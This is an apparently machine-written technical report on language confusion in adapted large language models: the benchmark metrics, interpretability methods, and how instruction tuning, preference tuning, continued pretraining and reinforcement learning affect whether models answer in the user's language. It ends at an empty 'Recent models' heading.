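# Language confusion in adapted language models and the case for a separate control over output language

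## What is language confusion, and what would a separate control over output language predict?

Language confusion is when a large language model fails to answer in the language its user asked for or would expect. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and gives an example. A user asked in Japanese for an article of at most 1,000 characters on the effects of rowing exercise, and Meta's chat model Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote it in English. The excerpt in the paper is wrong only in its language; it is fluent and on topic, covering cardiovascular health, muscle strength and endurance.

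Cases like this suggest that a model may work out what to say in one part of its computation and choose the language in another, so it can get the content right and the language wrong. If so, developers could fix wrong-language answers by correcting one small mechanism. If instead the same mechanism handles both, a fix would have to change much more of the model and could easily damage what the model does well. The question matters most for adapted models, which are pretrained models that have been trained further, because Marchisio and colleagues found that such training can make language confusion far worse or almost remove it.

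### Whole responses, lines and words

Language confusion can affect a whole response, a line, or a word. The English article on rowing is whole-response confusion. In line-level confusion, some lines are in the right language and others are not. For example, a user asked Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B in Chinese what oil is good for in everyday life. The first item of its list, on cooking, began in Chinese, switched to German mid-sentence, and continued with a German sentence about salad dressing. Word-level confusion is a stray word or phrase in the wrong language. When a user asked Cohere's Command R for primary-school teaching material on digital citizenship, in Korean, the model put the English word "would" in the middle of a Korean sentence and then continued in Korean.

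The confusion point is the position of the first token (a word or a piece of one) in an unintended language. In the Korean answer it is the position of "would", and in the Chinese answer it is where the German starts. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for any position where a token in a different language is among the candidates, whether or not the model picks it. Counts of confusion points under the two definitions therefore measure different things.

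Mixing languages can be correct. Bilingual people alternate between languages on purpose, which linguists call code-switching, and Marchisio and colleagues chose the word "confusion" for mixing that is an error. A Japanese writer will type "AI" in Latin letters, a Chinese programmer wants code with English keywords and Chinese comments, and a student of French wants French phrases quoted in an English explanation. A rule against all foreign words would prevent these uses.

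The intended language depends on how the user makes the request. In the monolingual setting, the user implicitly asks for an answer in the language of the prompt. In the cross-lingual setting, the user explicitly asks for output in a different language, for instance with an English prompt that ends "Reply in Turkish". Translation researchers already knew a version of the cross-lingual failure as off-target translation. In a third case, the user mixes two languages in one prompt and the model has to infer from context which one to answer in. *OLA* (2026) studies this case, which Marchisio and colleagues leave out.

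### What the benchmark counts

Marchisio and colleagues published their definitions together with a test, the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. Nine use the Latin script (English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) and six use other scripts (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Hindi and Arabic). The benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts and 4,500 cross-lingual ones. The cross-lingual prompts are all in English and ask for output in one of the other 14 languages, with the instruction at the start, at the end, or inside the request ("Generate an essay in Korean"). A third of them are complex prompts with a median length of 159 words, while the median in every other collection is under 20. The researchers removed prompts that call for a single word, a list, code or equations, because language-identification software does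 badly on such text, and they cut off every response at 100 tokens. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses both the monolingual and cross-lingual settings.

The marking is automatic. To check lines, the researchers split each response at its line breaks and pass each line to fastText, a small classifier that guesses the language of a text. To check words, they use two cruder rules. They look for English dictionary words if the intended language has a non-Latin script, and for non-Latin characters if it has a Latin script.

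Three scores come out of this. Let $R$ be the set of all responses, $E_L$ the responses with at least one wrong-language line, and $E_W$ the responses with at least one wrong-language word. The line-level pass rate (LPR), the word-level pass rate (WPR) and the overall language confusion pass rate (LCPR) are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}, \qquad \text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}.$$

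Suppose a model gives 100 responses and 20 of them contain a wrong-language line. The LPR is 80%. The word-level check covers only the other 80 responses. If 8 of those contain a wrong-language word, 72 pass, and the WPR is 72/80, or 90%. The LCPR is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 80 × 90 / 170, which is 84.7%. This is higher than the share of clean responses, which is 72%.

The harmonic mean keeps a high score on one metric from hiding a very low score on the other. Marchisio and colleagues imagine a model that answers one Arabic prompt in a hundred in Arabic and the rest in English. Its LPR is 1%, but its WPR is 100%, because the single Arabic response contains no English word. The ordinary average of the two scores is about 50%, while the harmonic mean is about 2%.

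The LPR also fails a ten-line answer with one English line just as it fails a wholly English answer, so the score can make the text look much worse than it is. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports that, in the cross-lingual setting, 53.4% of the lines that Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote were in the right language, but only 30.3% of its responses passed. When a paper reports only one of these measures, it is worth checking which.

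Automatic identification misses a good deal:

- The line check skips any line of four words or fewer, because fastText is unreliable on short text.
- An English word in a Spanish or Turkish answer passes the word check, since its letters belong to the Latin script. In a Korean or Arabic answer the check looks only for English, so a stray Chinese or German word passes.
- fastText has trouble telling close relatives apart when the output is short. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, count letters that only one of the two languages has (Norwegian æ and ø against Swedish ä and ö) to get round this.
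- A response that drifts into English after its hundredth token passes. Models differ in how much text they fit into 100 tokens, and a model that writes short answers has fewer chances to fail.
- All prompts are single turns, and all answers are judged against the standard variety of a language.

The larger gap is that none of the scores measures content. A good English answer to a Japanese question and English nonsense each count as one failure. The benchmark can therefore show how often the language goes wrong, and for which models, but testing why it goes wrong requires a separate measure of whether the content is still good.

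Rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers measure confusion differently. Zhang and colleagues count a response as confused if even one character is wrongly in another script. By that measure, GPT-5-Chat, a leading commercial model of 2025, put stray Latin letters into 0.67% of its translations. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) scores tokens, lines and whole responses separately, and averages the share of wrong material instead of passing or failing each response.

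### From a prompt to the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Zhang and colleagues classify 94,666 of these as Latin-script, 27,658 as Chinese or Japanese, 10,355 as symbols, and the remaining 19,257 as other, including Arabic, Hebrew, Thai and Korean.

The model passes the text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. At every token position it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Nie and colleagues write the work of one layer as

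$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l},$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $A_i^l$ comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. The term $F_i^l$ comes from the feed-forward neurons, which work on each position by itself; each neuron adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how active the neuron is. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask what any one head or neuron contributed, and can take that contribution out.

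After the last layer comes the output vocabulary layer. It holds one vector $e_i$ for each token in the vocabulary and scores the token against the final state $h$:

$$\text{logit}_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos(h, e_i).$$

A token can thus score high because its vector points in the same direction as the state, or merely because its vector is long.

The model turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, usually with two settings that limit the randomness. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a total $p$. Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example with the prompt "the quick brown" and five candidates: "fox", "dog", "cube", the Chinese word for fox, and "after". With $p$ at 0.75 and the temperature at 1, four candidates remain, and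 the model draws the Chinese word 16.2% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, only the three most likely English words remain, so the Chinese word can't appear. At 0.3, only "fox" is left. Greedy decoding, the limiting case, always takes the most likely token.

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Developers then adapt the base model in several ways. Continued pretraining is more next-token training, in this report usually on text in a new language. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good responses. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of responses, towards the one in each pair that people or a scoring model preferred. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. These steps matter for language confusion because their text can be almost entirely English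 even when the pretraining text was not.

### Reading and changing the internal state

Two methods read a middle layer directly. The logit lens applies the output vocabulary layer to a middle layer's state to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a small correction, trained separately for each layer, because middle layers do not use quite the same coordinates as the last one. Nie and colleagues count how many of the ten most likely tokens at each layer are English and how many are in the target language, to see at which layer the target language becomes dominant.

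Such a picture shows only a correlation. Srivastav (2026) points out in *Steering the Language Axis* that a state may contain readable information about language that later layers never use. To find out whether something in the state matters, one has to change it and watch the output, and there are three main ways to do this.

In activation patching, researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another. Qian and Scherrer apply this to translation. They pick sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They then copy the state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, from the good run into the bad one. If the translation improves, the copied state may have carried the meaning of the sentence or only something general, such as a signal to write in English. To tell these apart,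 they repeat the experiment with a state from an unrelated sentence. If that works just as well, the meaning cannot have been what helped. Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English also share a target language, so a patch between them cannot change the output language, and any gain has to come from content.

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream. Srivastav finds a direction $d$ that separates the states of two languages, measures the average distance $\Delta$ between the two languages along it, and computes

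$$h' = h + \alpha \, \Delta \, d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector that gets added is the steering vector. A push of this size might disturb the model enough to change its language whatever the direction, so Srivastav also adds random vectors of equal length as a control.

Ablation switches something off, and researchers then see what stops working. For a direction, Srivastav uses

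$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\, d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average state. In two dimensions, with $\mu$ at zero and $d$ horizontal, take the state (3, 4). Steering with $\alpha\Delta = 2$ moves it to (5, 4). Ablation moves it to (0, 4). In both cases the vertical coordinate is untouched, and if the content sits there, it is still present after the edit. Whether the later layers still make proper use of it is another matter, and only the output can settle that. Researchers also ablate single neurons, attention heads, and features. A feature is a direction from a large dictionary that a helper network, a sparse autoencoder, learns so as to rebuild each state from a small number of entries.

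A failed intervention is weak evidence that a signal is absent. Qian and Scherrer warn that they patch only one layer and one token position at a time, so a signal their patches fail to move may travel through other positions or several layers at once.

### The separate-control account

Several groups have proposed that multilingual models work in three stages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes these as mapping the input into a shared concept space, processing the concepts there, and mapping the result to the output language. A shared concept representation is an internal state that stands for the same meaning whatever the input language. The separate-control account keeps these stages and adds two claims about the last one. The first is that a distinct mechanism, the output-language control, determines which language the concept is expressed in. The second is that ordinary training leaves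 this mechanism weak, so it fails even in models that can read and write the language well.

Psychologists have proposed something similar for people. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares the translation model NLLB-200 with a theory of bilingual reading by Dijkstra and van Heuven, in which a written word activates entries in a single mental lexicon for all the reader's languages, and a separate decision system downstream selects the language of the response. In NLLB-200 the division is built in. A special token tells the model which language to write, and nothing has to be inferred. A chat model usually gets no such token, so it has to pick up the language from the prompt, and here a weak control would do its damage. The same paper finds that the part of NLLB-200 that reads the input represents a word $c$ in language $\ell$ roughly as a sum,

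$$\mathbf{e}_{c,\ell} = \bar{\mathbf{e}} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c + \boldsymbol{\ell} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{c,\ell},$$

that is, an average, plus a vector for the concept, plus a vector for the language, plus an error. This is the arrangement that the account would like to find on the writing side of a chat model: exchange the language vector, keep the concept vector, and the same thought should come out in another language.

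If the control is weak, the most likely reason is the instruction-tuning data. If nearly every example has an English prompt and an English answer, then "answer in the user's language" and "answer in English" fit the examples equally well, so training does not favour the rule that users want.

The account makes four predictions.

1. Wrong-language answers keep their content. The English article on rowing should be about as good as the one that the same model writes when the user asks in English. (A Japanese article is a less fair comparison, because the model may simply write better in English.) If answers in the wrong language are also off topic or more often false, something other than the choice of language has failed.
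2. An intervention can change the language while the content stays. Patching or steering should turn an answer in Chinese into an English answer that gives the same facts, and should do so far more reliably than a random push of equal size.
3. Removing the control alters the language and spares the content. After the ablation the model should still answer the question, probably in some default language, and should not collapse into nonsense. The reverse ought to hold too, so that ablating the components that carry the content damages the answer and leaves its language alone.
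4. A little training repairs the fault. The vocabulary, grammar and knowledge are already in place, so a modest number of multilingual examples should be enough. If what they strengthen is a general rule about following the user's language, the repair should also carry over to languages that were not among the examples.

Rival explanations make some of the same predictions as the separate-control account, so tests of the predictions that differ are much more informative. More than one explanation could also be true, since a stray English "would" and a whole article in English could easily have different causes.

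Sampling and vocabulary bias could cause the switches without any fault in an internal control. The model's final state might favour the right language, but the model could still draw a wrong-language token by chance or because that token has a long vector in the output vocabulary layer. Zhang and colleagues find that such long vectors are common for languages with plenty of training text. The content would be preserved in this case too, so the first prediction does little to distinguish this explanation from a failure of a separate language control.

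Language and content could be entangled throughout the network, so that no intervention changes one without affecting the other. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that the same English concept ends up in a different place in the model depending on which second language the training included. This suggests entanglement, though the paper's controls do not identify the mechanism. The second and third predictions bear on this possibility.

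Some confusion may consist of wording errors, in which the model selects the right output language but fails to produce a word in it and substitutes one from a language it was trained on more. In a selection error, by contrast, the model selects the wrong language. Wording errors could explain single stray words but hardly the article on rowing, in which every sentence is English.

Finally, tuning may teach a preference for the wrong language, which would make the control strong but wrongly set. *CC-Tuning* (2025) describes an earlier tuning method, SDRRL, whose training data often paired a prompt in one language with a response in another. Models tuned this way frequently switched out of the prompt's language. A little corrective data might reverse such a preference as quickly as it would strengthen a weak control, so testing the fourth prediction alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

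## Which kinds of adaptation make a model answer in the wrong language?

Instruction tuning can either cause or fix language confusion. In 2024 Marchisio and colleagues used the monolingual prompts from their benchmark to compare four base models with the chat models that Meta and Cohere had built from them. The scores are line-level pass rates (LPR) in percent, and the six languages are Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

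| Model | Six languages, base | Six languages, tuned | All 15 languages, base | All 15 languages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 | 97.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 | 94.8 | 46.0 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 99.2 |

After tuning, the two Llama models answered prompts in these six languages mostly in English, while the Command models became nearly perfect at answering in the right language. The damage to Llama varied by language. The tuned Llama 2 still passed on 95.7% of Spanish prompts and 88.9% of Russian ones, but on only 0.3% of Arabic prompts and none of the Korean ones. Closeness to English doesn't explain this very well, since German is a close relative of English but scored 59.0% with Llama 2 and 31.0% with Llama 3, in both cases well below Russian.

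Marchisio and colleagues attributed the Llama result to instruction tuning that was too centred on English. They had only inferred this from the outputs, so they tested it by tuning a base model themselves.

### Why a base model's score is hard to read

A base model has only learned to continue text, and it may continue a question without answering it. Command R Base often translated a non-English instruction instead of answering it. These translations failed the line check, although the model had done a different task rather than chosen the wrong language for its answer. A base model can also pass without answering, for example by following a Korean question with three more Korean questions, because the check tests only language. Llama 2 70B's score of 98.5 therefore doesn't show that it gave good answers in Korean or Arabic.

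The scores also don't follow the models' general ability. Command R+ is the stronger of the two Command models and Llama 3 is stronger than Llama 2, but in each pair the stronger base model was more confused.

The researchers tested Command R Base with worked examples in front of the prompt, to show that its task was to answer. They machine-translated five English question-and-answer pairs and always showed them in languages other than the one being tested, so that the model could not copy the language of the example. The monolingual LPR rose from 86.2 to 94.1 with one example and to 99.0 with five.

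So the base model could already tell that a question in Hindi calls for an answer in Hindi. Command R did not have to learn this from instruction tuning, and most of its apparent gain from tuning came from better recognising that the user wants an answer at all. The fall in the Llama scores is then worse than it looks, because tuning seems to have overridden something the base model could do.

### Tuning one base model in two ways

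The researchers made two tuned versions of Command R Base. They tuned one only on English data, first with instruction tuning on publicly available examples and then with preference tuning. They tuned the other on the English data plus multilingual data, most of it machine-translated. Its instruction-tuning data was still 90% English, while its preference data was half multilingual. The word-level pass rate (WPR) in the table covers only the six languages with non-Latin scripts.

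| Version of the model | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R Base | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Base, one example in the prompt | 94.1 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Base, five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
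| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |
| Command R as released | 98.6 | 96.3 | 68.1 | 94.0 |
| Command R as released, one example | 68.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 | 92.3 |

English-only tuning made monolingual confusion worse, and making a tenth of the data multilingual almost removed it. A large share of English in the data is evidently harmless if some of the rest is in other languages. This fits the idea that English-only examples don't show whether the rule is "answer in English" or "answer in the language of the question", since even a few Hindi questions with Hindi answers contradict the first rule.

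The average LPR fell from 86.2 to 77.8, but some languages improved. English-only instruction tuning cut the LPR from 94.9 to 54.1 in Arabic and from 92.0 to 64.0 in Turkish, while raising it from 74.0 to 96.0 in Italian and from 68.1 to 82.0 in Chinese. Plausibly, the tuning stopped the model from translating the prompt and led it to answer in English instead. If so, the average drop understates how often the tuning made the model answer in English.

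Scores fell in this experiment as they did for Llama, but by much less. Command R Base's average over the same six languages fell from 85.9 to about 69 with English-only instruction tuning and to about 65 with English preference tuning. Llama 2's average fell to 6. Meta may have tuned for longer, used different data, or started from a base model that was weaker in these languages. The experiment does not show which of these explains the difference.

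### Preference tuning and stray words

Preference tuning barely changed the monolingual LPR, but it led to more stray words in the wrong language. It lowered the WPR from 96.2 to 90.9 when applied after English instruction tuning, and from 95.5 to 93.4 after multilingual instruction tuning. Japanese was affected most, with a monolingual WPR of 100 for the base model, 88.1 after English instruction tuning and 84.4 after English preference tuning. *OLA* later found a related effect, with preference-tuned models producing letters from unrelated scripts far more often than base models.

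Marchisio and colleagues suggest an explanation based on other researchers' reports about direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. In those reports, the preferred and rejected responses both tend to become less likely as training goes on. The lost probability must shift to other outputs, which may include rare or unseen tokens.

This explanation doesn't fit the measurement well. For these six languages, the word check counts English words, and English preference data is full of common English words, which should have become less likely. The explanation works only if the intruding words were rare in that data. Marchisio and colleagues leave it as a hypothesis for others to test. They also suspect that some non-English tokens had already received too little training, so that at certain points no word in the right language is likely enough to keep an English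 word out, which would be a wording error.

In the cross-lingual setting, English preference tuning raised the line-level pass rate (LPR) from 78.3 to 85.7 but lowered the word-level pass rate (WPR) from 91.7 to 87.4. These opposite changes are hard to explain if a single weak control governs both whole lines and single words, because training that strengthened it should have improved both rates.

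### When the user asks for another language

Command R Base had an LPR of 1.1% on the cross-lingual prompts, because the most likely continuation of English text is more English. Its perfect WPR on these prompts is uninformative because it is based only on the few responses that passed. With five examples in the prompt, its LPR rose to 95.0%, higher than that of any tuned version.

When an English instruction named the output language, as in "Reply in French", English-only and multilingual instruction tuning did about equally well, at 78.3 and 78.2. Marchisio and colleagues think this is because English data is enough to teach a model to follow such instructions. English-only tuning therefore made the model better at answering in Arabic when explicitly asked to. The model could still write Arabic, but it was worse at inferring from an Arabic prompt that it should answer in Arabic.

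An earlier turn in another language can apparently outweigh the language of the actual question. In one test, the released Command R received a single example, formatted as an earlier turn of the conversation and again in a different language from the one being tested. The example raised the LPR from 68.1 to 82.9 in the cross-lingual setting but cut it from 98.6 to 68.3 in the monolingual setting, where English prompts did worst, with an LPR of 5.5. Command R can write English, so lack of skill cannot explain that result.

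### Two precedents

The problem first appeared in machine translation, where it is called off-target translation. A multilingual system trained mostly on pairs that include English can usually attempt a pair it has never seen, such as Korean to Arabic, but the output is sometimes in the wrong language. The user specifies the target language explicitly, so control over output language can fail even when the system doesn't have to infer which language the user wants.

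The second precedent is closer to instruction tuning. Researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model on a task in English only, then tested it on the same task in another language. Vu and colleagues (2022) were among the first to describe the wrong-language output that can follow, and Marchisio and colleagues list this work as a forerunner of their own. Li and Murray (2023) attributed the failure to fine-tuning making the model's internal representations more alike across languages. In their account, this helps a classifier, which should give a sentence the same label in any language, but harms a model that generates text, which needs representations that distinguish between languages.

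Under Li and Murray's explanation, the mechanism that chooses the language may be intact, but fine-tuning has erased the signal it uses. This is more specific than saying that the model's control over language is weak. English-only instruction tuning of a chat model follows the same pattern as these experiments, though a modern chat model is much larger and is trained on a far wider range of tasks.

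### Training pairs that cross languages

English-only data doesn't determine the right rule for choosing the output language, and some training data contradicts it. The clearest example is the data for SDRRL, which is meant to transfer a model's English abilities to its weaker languages. The data combines English instructions with versions of them that switch languages partway and with partial translations.

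*CC-Tuning* compares SDRRL with ordinary multilingual instruction tuning on about 20,000 instruction pairs in more than 60 languages. It measures how often fastText identifies the response as being in the same language as the prompt, on short factual questions, questions about a passage, and news summaries.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: facts | Llama 3.1 8B: passages | Llama 3.1 8B: summaries | Qwen2.5 7B: facts | Qwen2.5 7B: passages | Qwen2.5 7B: summaries |
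|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Multilingual pairs | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus an English copy | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus translation tasks | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus SDRRL data | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Adding an English copy of every pair made more than half of the data English but changed almost nothing. The question and answer in each of those pairs are still in the same language. Translation tasks involve two languages, but the instruction names the target language, and these tasks also did little harm. Only SDRRL, in which the language often changes without any request, produced severe confusion.

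The exact values deserve some caution because the researchers capped responses at 40 tokens, which gives fastText little text to classify. They print ten sample answers from an SDRRL model to Chinese questions about American football and count seven as English, but two of the seven are just the name "Jared Allen". However, Qwen2.5 scored at or near 1.00 on the same test after ordinary tuning, so poor identification of short answers can't explain a fall to 0.54.

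This case is awkward for the separate-control account. The models changed language, but SDRRL seems to have trained them to do so rather than leaving the choice of language untrained.

### Continued pretraining for a new language

Continued pretraining is the usual way to extend a model to a language that its developers neglected. According to *OLA*, *LLaMA Beyond English* (Zhao et al., 2024) and *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (Yoo et al., 2025) found that models adapted in this way switch language mid-response more often than others. *OLA* does not give a rate.

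The best-controlled evidence on the role of English in such training comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025). They trained several models further on about 4.6 billion tokens of Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, once with the new language alone and once with English making up 20% of the text. They then tested whether the models could still infer from the prompt what to do. Losing that ability could plausibly cause language confusion, which they did not measure.

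Their test for this has no natural language in it. The prompt shows a few lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one of its members:

- 85, 24, 63: 85
- 29, 47, 79: 79
- 59, 77, 41: 77
- 19, 81, 88:

The model has to infer that it should give the largest number. Llama 2 7B got 44.7% of such items right before the extra training, 43.4% after training on Basque with English, and 20.1% after training on Basque alone. Yet the two trained versions predicted Basque text about equally well. Their perplexity on unseen Basque text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, fell from 23.64 to 3.35 with English and to 3.58 without. On multiple-choice questions in Basque, the version trained with English scored 34.1% and the other 28.9%, up from 27.4% before the extra training.

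When training included no English, performance on the lists dropped almost to zero in the first few steps and then recovered slowly. The parameters moved further in the first ten steps than those of the version trained with English did in the entire run. Adding English only during the first tenth of training prevented most of the loss in performance.

A model can therefore become fluent in a new language while losing some of its ability to infer from the prompt what kind of output to produce. The separate-control account predicts a split of this general kind, and a model in that state might well choose languages badly, but this is a guess, because a multiple-choice test records only a letter. The effect was also smaller in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the version trained on Basque alone scored within a point of the other version on both the lists and the Basque questions.

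Elhady and colleagues also cite the developers' report that Llama 2's pretraining data was 0.03% Indonesian and less than 0.005% Arabic. After Meta's instruction tuning, Llama 2 70B had a pass rate of 62.0% on the Indonesian prompts in the Language Confusion Benchmark and 0.3% on the Arabic ones. Two languages are too few to establish a trend, and these two also differ in script, but scarce pretraining data could plausibly explain the part of Llama 2's collapse that English-only tuning of Command R Base did not reproduce.

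### Reinforcement learning and the language of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they give an answer. Developers train this working with reinforcement learning. In the most common recipe a program checks the final answer and gives a reward if it is right. The algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model make several attempts at each problem and compares them. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

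$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The reward depends only on the answer, so training favors whichever language leads to more right answers. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Ukrainian problem, six in Ukrainian and two in English. Both English attempts and one Ukrainian attempt are right. The average reward is 3/8, and the standard deviation is 0.48. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives right attempts an advantage of 1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. The average advantage is 1.29 for the English attempts and −0.43 for the Ukrainian ones, so the update makes the model more likely to write in English.

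*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) documents this drift and calls it cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated a standard set of grade-school maths problems into five languages and trained three small models on each translation separately. OLMo 2 1B had previously learned almost entirely from English text, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B had learned from more multilingual text. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on maths problems in the target language, then the share of words in that language after training.

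| Training language | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +34.3, 0.3% | +7.4, 94.1% | +1.3, 92.9% |
| Japanese | +45.4, 2.3% | +6.6, 96.4% | +7.5, 95.8% |
| Korean | +39.9, 14.3% | +14.5, 82.4% | +3.5, 94.3% |
| Thai | +27.2, 1.4% | +16.3, 84.1% | +31.7, 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | +37.8, 0.3% | +17.1, 0.3% | +4.9, 99.3% |

Accuracy rose by 17 to 45 points in the seven of fifteen runs where the model almost entirely stopped using the language of the problems, and by 1 to 16 points in the other eight. For Llama in Ukrainian, the switch in language and the jump in accuracy both happened between steps 100 and 250 of training.

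This supports the idea that the models improved by switching to English, but Llama's results show that a model can improve without switching. It gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing 84% Thai, almost as much as it gained in Ukrainian by no longer writing Ukrainian at all. Training on harder problems made the switch more likely. Qwen2.5 wrote 94.0% Korean after training on the Korean grade-school problems, but 14.5% when harder problems were added. Its accuracy on a tougher maths test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, though training on harder problems would presumably have helped with that test in any language.

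When the researchers added a reward for staying in Ukrainian, Llama stayed in Ukrainian and lost a modest part of its gain. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) studied such rewards on a much larger scale in *GRPO Beyond English*, with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and 11 training languages. A correct answer earned 50% more reward if its reasoning was in the desired language, which was English in some runs and the language of the prompt in others.

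Both rewards usually produced the intended language. Among models trained in a single language, 90.7% of attempts were in English when English earned the bonus, and 94.9% were in the prompt's language when that earned it. Models scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average when reasoning in English, depending on the model, though the gaps were larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Earlier studies had found drops of ten points or more for reasoning in other languages, but they mostly forced a model to reason in a language it had never practised reasoning in. A few small models still had large drops. Gemma 3 1B, for instance, lost more than ten points on easy maths in Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

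Monolingual training data is ambiguous, because a model rewarded for Japanese reasoning on Japanese problems could learn either to use the prompt's language or to always use Japanese. The models that Dobler and colleagues trained on one language learned some of each. On prompts in languages outside their training, they reasoned in the training language 51.0% of the time, in the prompt's language 35.0%, and in English 9.0%. Models rewarded in all 11 training languages consistently reasoned in the prompt's language, including in Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which were not among them.

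Language drift under reinforcement learning is thus easy to produce and fairly easy to prevent. An accuracy reward steadily pushes the model towards answering in English, and a modest reward in the other direction stops the drift, which does not seem to come from a weak control over output language.

### Do wrong-language answers keep their content?

The separate-control account predicts that a model can answer in the wrong language and still get the content right. Marchisio and colleagues found large differences between tuning methods, but their scores don't measure whether the content is correct, so they leave this prediction untested. It is easier to test on maths problems, because a checker can mark a number whatever the language around it.

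The maths results agree with the prediction. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 solved 25.5% of the Chinese problems, writing about three quarters of its words in Chinese. Afterwards it solved 59.8% and wrote almost no Chinese, so it must have understood many of the Chinese problems that it solved in English. In a Chinese run that had collapsed, training had increased the share of problems that the model solved in both Chinese and English, and reduced the share that it could solve only in English.

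A stricter test compares these answers with the ones the model gives when the user asks in English, and there the agreement is weaker. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, accuracy across the runs stayed noticeably higher on English problems than on the translated ones. Some of that gap may come from the model reading the other language less well, or from errors in the machine translation.

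A more serious limit to this evidence is that reinforcement learning keeps the language switches that led to right answers and discards the rest, so the wrong-language answers that survive it are bound to be fairly good. An English article written in reply to a Japanese request has not been through that selection. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the Qwen2.5 model that had switched to English scored 33.4%, against 31.5% for the one that had not. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

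SDRRL tested the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where scores don't depend on the language of the reply. The confused Qwen2.5 model beat the ordinarily tuned one on two of them, scoring 80.7% to 70.1% on choosing the right ending for a story. The confused Llama 3.1 model did worse than its ordinarily tuned counterpart on all three. On the benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored between 29.7% and 29.8% in each of ten languages, as a model would if it gave the same answer to every question. The tuning therefore seems to have damaged more than the choice of language, at least in Llama.

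Open-ended answers are harder to mark. The usual method, which *CC-Tuning* uses, counts an answer as right if it contains the expected wording, so a correct English answer to a Chinese question can be marked wrong only because it is in English. Partly for this reason, the paper reports no open-ended accuracy for SDRRL. A fair test would need bilingual judges to compare wrong-language replies with the replies to the same request in English. None of these tuning studies did that for ordinary chat, so the support for the prediction there comes from examples, such as the fluent and relevant English article on rowing.

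### Recent models

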